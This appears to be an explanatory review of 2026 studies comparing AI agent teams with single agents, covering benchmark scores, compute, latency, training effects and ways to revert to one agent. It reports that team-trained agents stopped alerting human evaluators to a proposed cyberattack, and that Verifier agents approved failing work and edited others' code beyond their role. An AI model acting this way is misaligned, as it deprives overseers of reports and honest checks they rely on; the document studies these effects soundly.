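| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Hard search questions | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Financial analysis | 38.1% | 43.7% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
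| Repairing software | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

The organization did not help with coding. It solved 37 of the 89 command-line tasks, compared with 43 for the single agent, and the two scored less than a point apart in a test of rebuilding whole programs. One likely reason is that the parts of a program depend heavily on one another. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's research team, which considers most coding a poor fit for teams for this reason. In software repair, the single agent solved 14 of 51 tasks, the full organization 12, and an organization with at most two specialists 18. These scores are imprecise because they come from one attempt at each of the 51 tasks.

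### More computing or more colleagues

The organization wrote four to eight times as many tokens as the single agent on 11 of the 12 benchmarks that Zarov and colleagues timed. Its higher scores might therefore come from extra computing rather than cooperation, so the researchers added the agent that works longer. On the 11 benchmarks where the organization beat the ordinary single agent, its average gain, calculated from the scores, was 6.3 points. The longer-working agent gained 5.1 points, so extra work by one agent recovered about four fifths of the organization's gain.

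Even that figure overstates the organization's advantage, because it leaves out the benchmarks where the organization did no better than the single agent. Across all 14 benchmarks with this comparison, the organization scored only about 0.4 points higher than the longer-working agent.

On average, the organization also scored less than a point higher than the eight separate agents, but the gap varied widely by task. It scored 11.8 points higher on professional tasks, which require dividing the work and combining the results, and 7.8 points lower on search questions, where one of the eight attempts often finds the answer and the model can recognize it.

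The clearest difference is in time. Real running times depend on how busy the servers are, so Zarov and colleagues calculated a "derived latency" instead. It assumes an agent reads 15,000 tokens per second and writes 50, then adds the time its tools took. Agents that work at the same time do not add to the total unless one has to wait for another.

By this measure, the longer-working agent took about three times as long as the organization. It averaged 132 minutes on a proof problem, while the organization averaged 48. At 50 tokens per second, that is enough time to write nearly 400,000 tokens one after another. In the organization, only 26 to 50% of the tokens usually lay on the longest chain of dependent work, and other agents wrote the rest in parallel. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organization because selection couldn't begin until the slowest attempt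 had finished.

An ordinary single agent stops when it has an answer, so the threefold difference does not apply to it. On 11 of the 12 benchmarks, the organization took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long as that agent. A developer who gives up the organization can therefore either accept lower scores on many tasks and save most of the computing, or recover most of the lost points by waiting about three times as long.

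How much an organization gains also depends on how much time it has. Zarov and colleagues gave an earlier version of the model 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a report, with unlimited time to write it up. The single agent did better only at three minutes, when the organization had spent much of its time hiring and planning. On 49 open-ended research and engineering problems, organizations limited to two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. But after 12 hours they were only about one point ahead on a 100-point scale, and the eight-specialist organization was slightly behind the single agent.

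### Whether training in a team weakened the single agent

The single agent in these comparisons used the same trained weights as the organization. If training had made the model worse at working alone, that damage would account for part of the organization's advantage.

During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average combines the single agent with organizations of up to two, four and eight specialists, so the single agent may not have improved. Its average was 48.7% at the end. If it had also started at 48.7%, the organizations would have started at an average of about 45.5%. This is possible because a model with no practice in an organization can do worse there than alone.

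More specific results make it unlikely that the single agent got worse. On the 12-hour problems, Zarov and colleagues report improvement at every organization size, including the single agent, which they count as the smallest. In financial analysis, the combined average rose from 24.1% to 41.5%. The single agent could have failed to improve there only if it started at 38% or more while the organizations started at 19% or less.

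Avalon-M1-Mini, which Zarov and colleagues trained, can also be compared with Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model. When both worked alone, Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher on 17 of 18 benchmarks. In software repair, for example, it scored 27.5% and Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.8%. Training mostly in teams can therefore produce a capable solo agent. But the two models also learned from different examples and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the team. Isolating it would require a copy trained only to work alone, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computing, which Zarov and colleagues did not have the resources to train.

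The training also protected the ability to work alone. One attempt in five used a single agent, but these supplied only about a tenth of the training tokens. A model that lost its solo skills would have received less reward on those attempts. In *Dictyostelium*, selection likewise acts on the solitary amoebae in every cycle. A model trained without any solo attempts might lose more when it has to work alone.

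Some models perform better alone than as a team. When Zarov and colleagues ran Nemotron 3 Super as an eight-specialist organization, it scored 2.7 points lower on average than it did alone in the same software. Inkling Small, a larger model, scored 5.2 points lower. Both may have struggled with unfamiliar software rather than with cooperation, but either way their developers would lose nothing by dissolving the team.

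### Comparisons at equal cost and with enforced roles

A team that does no better than one agent can appear better if it gets more computing. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They kept the weights of a 7-billion-weight model fixed and let an automatic search improve its prompts. The search had the same total number of model calls whether it was improving a single agent or a team of a Planner, an Executor and a Critic.

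On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded at 103 and the single agent at 101, a difference of 0.015 in success rate that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). The search left the Planner's and Critic's prompts empty, and all the improvement came from the Executor's prompt. The team and the single agent had equal budgets only during the search. In the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0, with no clear benefit.

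The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The two systems had different outcomes on only 16 tasks, and the team did better on nine of them. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the team doing four points worse than the single agent to seven points better. On 80 shopping tasks, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could also be due to chance.

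One small model playing all three roles may have had little to gain from dividing the work. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the roles differ in what they can see and do. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit anything. The Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then accepts or rejects the work. Operating-system permissions enforce these limits, so the agents have to pass information to one another.

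Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks under five conditions, always with the same model, Gemini-3 Flash:

- a single agent with full access
- a single agent with only the Executor's access
- the full team
- the team without its Planner
- the team without its Verifier

On average, the full team scored 0.5 points more than the single agent with full access, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the Planner lowered the team's score by 2.4 points, but removing the Verifier raised it by 5.5. In a separate experiment with models from three companies, Verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic check.

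The average difference was small because the team's gains on some tasks offset its losses on others. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth. On the rest, it scored about 7 to 10 points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams improve performance when a single agent struggles and reduce it when the agent is already doing well.

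Part of this pattern could be a statistical effect. Some tasks fall into the lowest group because the single agent was unlucky, and a second attempt by the same agent would also tend to score higher. Grouping the tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing the team with another set would remove this effect. An earlier comparison of 260 configurations, which Zarov and colleagues cite, also found that the benefit of coordination shrank as the single agent got stronger. But it shares its lead author and several co-authors with *TeamBench*, so it is not independent confirmation.

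Agents that serve different people can lose even more by working separately. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator serve everyone. The users had to share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The coordinator achieved better results for the users as a group in all four settings. In the computing budget setting with Claude Opus 5, for example, the coordinator reached 64% of the best possible outcome, while separate agents that could message one another reached 30%.

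Better instructions could reverse the result. At the clinic, separate agents handled 70.5% of urgent patients successfully, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. After Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to book same-day visits and act on information from other callers, their success rate rose to 95.3%. Dividing the work therefore hadn't made their earlier failures unavoidable. The coordinator might also have improved with the extra instructions, but it didn't receive them.

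These comparisons suggest that replacing a team with one agent hurts performance when a task can be split into parts and the result is needed quickly. The loss is clearest on professional tasks, where an ordinary single agent scores 15.6 points lower than the team and one that works longer still scores 4 points lower. On proofs, a single agent can recover nearly all of the loss if it has three times as long. Replacing the team may lose nothing on coding tasks, or with models that have not learned to work in an organization.

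The loss could be much greater for very large teams. Zarov and colleagues report that a group of about 10,000 agents working at once produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that nobody attempted it with one agent. If that many agents each wrote continuously for a day, a single agent would need about 27 years to write as much. It might not need to write as much, so how much would be lost by using one agent is unknown.

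### Ways back to one agent

The simplest way to turn a team back into a single agent is to delete the role prompts and let one copy of the model do the task. Avalon-M1-Mini's single-agent scores measure the result directly, because the weights are the same and the only change is that the hiring stops. Yang and colleagues tested a milder change by removing the role text but keeping all three agents, and the first answers were no less accurate.

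Restoring saved weights reverses changes that deleting a prompt cannot, but it also discards everything the model has learned since those weights were saved. If team training improved the model's solo work, as it probably did for Avalon-M1-Mini, the restored model would be a worse solo agent.

Training in a team can change more than skill, so a developer might still want an older copy. Zarov and colleagues ran simulations in which other agents urged groups of agents to join a cyberattack. The groups refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which any member alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero at step 186 and stayed there. The experiment does not show why, or whether a single agent would also have stopped reporting. If the change is in the weights, the developer could reverse it by loading the copy from step 50, but not by deleting the role prompts.

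The comparison with evolution is limited mainly because AI models can be restored from saved copies. A yeast lineage has no stored copy of its single-celled ancestor, so it can return to single-celled life only through new mutations. Every intermediate form has to survive, and the yeast that do return still carry most of the changes that accumulated in the group. Reloading a model's saved weights removes all the changes at once, however many there are, and neither type of ratchet can prevent that. Biologists can do something similar for yeast by thawing an ancestral sample, but this option isn't available to the evolving yeast itself.

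A ratchet in the weights can therefore trap only developers who have no usable copy of the earlier weights or who cannot do without what the model learned later. Giving this up becomes harder as the model learns more while working in the team.

Retraining could avoid this loss by teaching the current model to work alone while keeping its other skills. The experiments on team-trained agents described here did not retrain them for solo work, so how much training that would take is unknown. Retraining could also have side effects. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, narrow solo training made models less useful to their teams on unfamiliar problems.

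Developers can also build one agent to do the whole team's work. In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a small trained component to a model and kept the model's own weights fixed. The component stores a set of directions in which to shift the model's internal activity. These directions started from seven roles, including mathematician, skeptic and doctor. For each question, the component selects a few directions, combines them and applies the result once. The model then answers without discussion between agents.

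On five sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and medicine, this single agent performed about as well as the best of four teams that used role prompts. With one base model, the agent and the best team both averaged 69.3%, compared with 65.9% for the unmodified model. With another, the agent averaged 71.5%, the best team 72.4% and the unmodified model 69.7%. Zeng and colleagues report that the agent used about a twentieth as many tokens as the teams.

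Most of the team's benefit on these questions therefore did not require separate agents. But the models' weights were fixed, so no agent had become dependent on its partners through training. The questions were also short enough to answer in one go. One agent would still take longer than a team to finish a task with hours of work and many independent parts.

### Dependence outside the agents

Even a fully capable agent cannot replace a team if the surrounding software does not give it the permissions it needs. In *TeamBench*, a single agent with only the Executor's permissions could not read the full requirements. An administrator could solve this by granting more access, without changing the agent.

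But replacing the team with one agent would remove the safeguard of independent checking. When Kim and colleagues assigned roles only through prompts, Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times when the roles had separate permissions and message histories. About the same share of tasks passed either way. An organization that values independent checking might therefore keep the team even if one agent would score just as well.

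*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own identity token for the systems it can use, and the servers reject requests without a valid token. Every task involves at least two departments. If the company kept its permissions and removed all but one agent, that agent could not complete any task as designed.

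Giving one agent access to everything might even improve the results, because many failures happened when agents handed work to one another. Agents often left out information that another agent needed, or failed to hand over the task. On operational tasks with several stages, the best overall model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole tasks. But Yu and colleagues compared different models under the same permissions, so their main results do not show how one agent with full access would perform.

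The software that runs the agents can also affect how well a single agent performs. Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small both scored higher as single agents in OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, than in the software that Zarov and colleagues built for organizations. A developer who removed the specialists but kept that software could mistake a poor fit with the software for a weak agent. The two programs differ in many ways, so this result does not show that the team features caused the lower scores.

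These are all experimental systems, and it is still a conjecture that businesses will come to depend on AI teams in the same way. It could happen if, for example, a company's tests required a message from a Reviewer, its rules called for approval by two agents, and its staff knew which agent to ask about which problem. The team would then be entrenched in Wimsatt's sense, because much else would depend on it. Restoring the agents' old weights would not change those tests, rules or habits.

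A company could test this by replacing a working team with one agent that has the same combined permissions, then recording what else it had to change. If the agent did the work well but the company had to rewrite dozens of tests and procedures, most of the effort of going back to one agent would be in changing things other than the agents. The company could repeat the test as the system aged to see whether that effort was growing.
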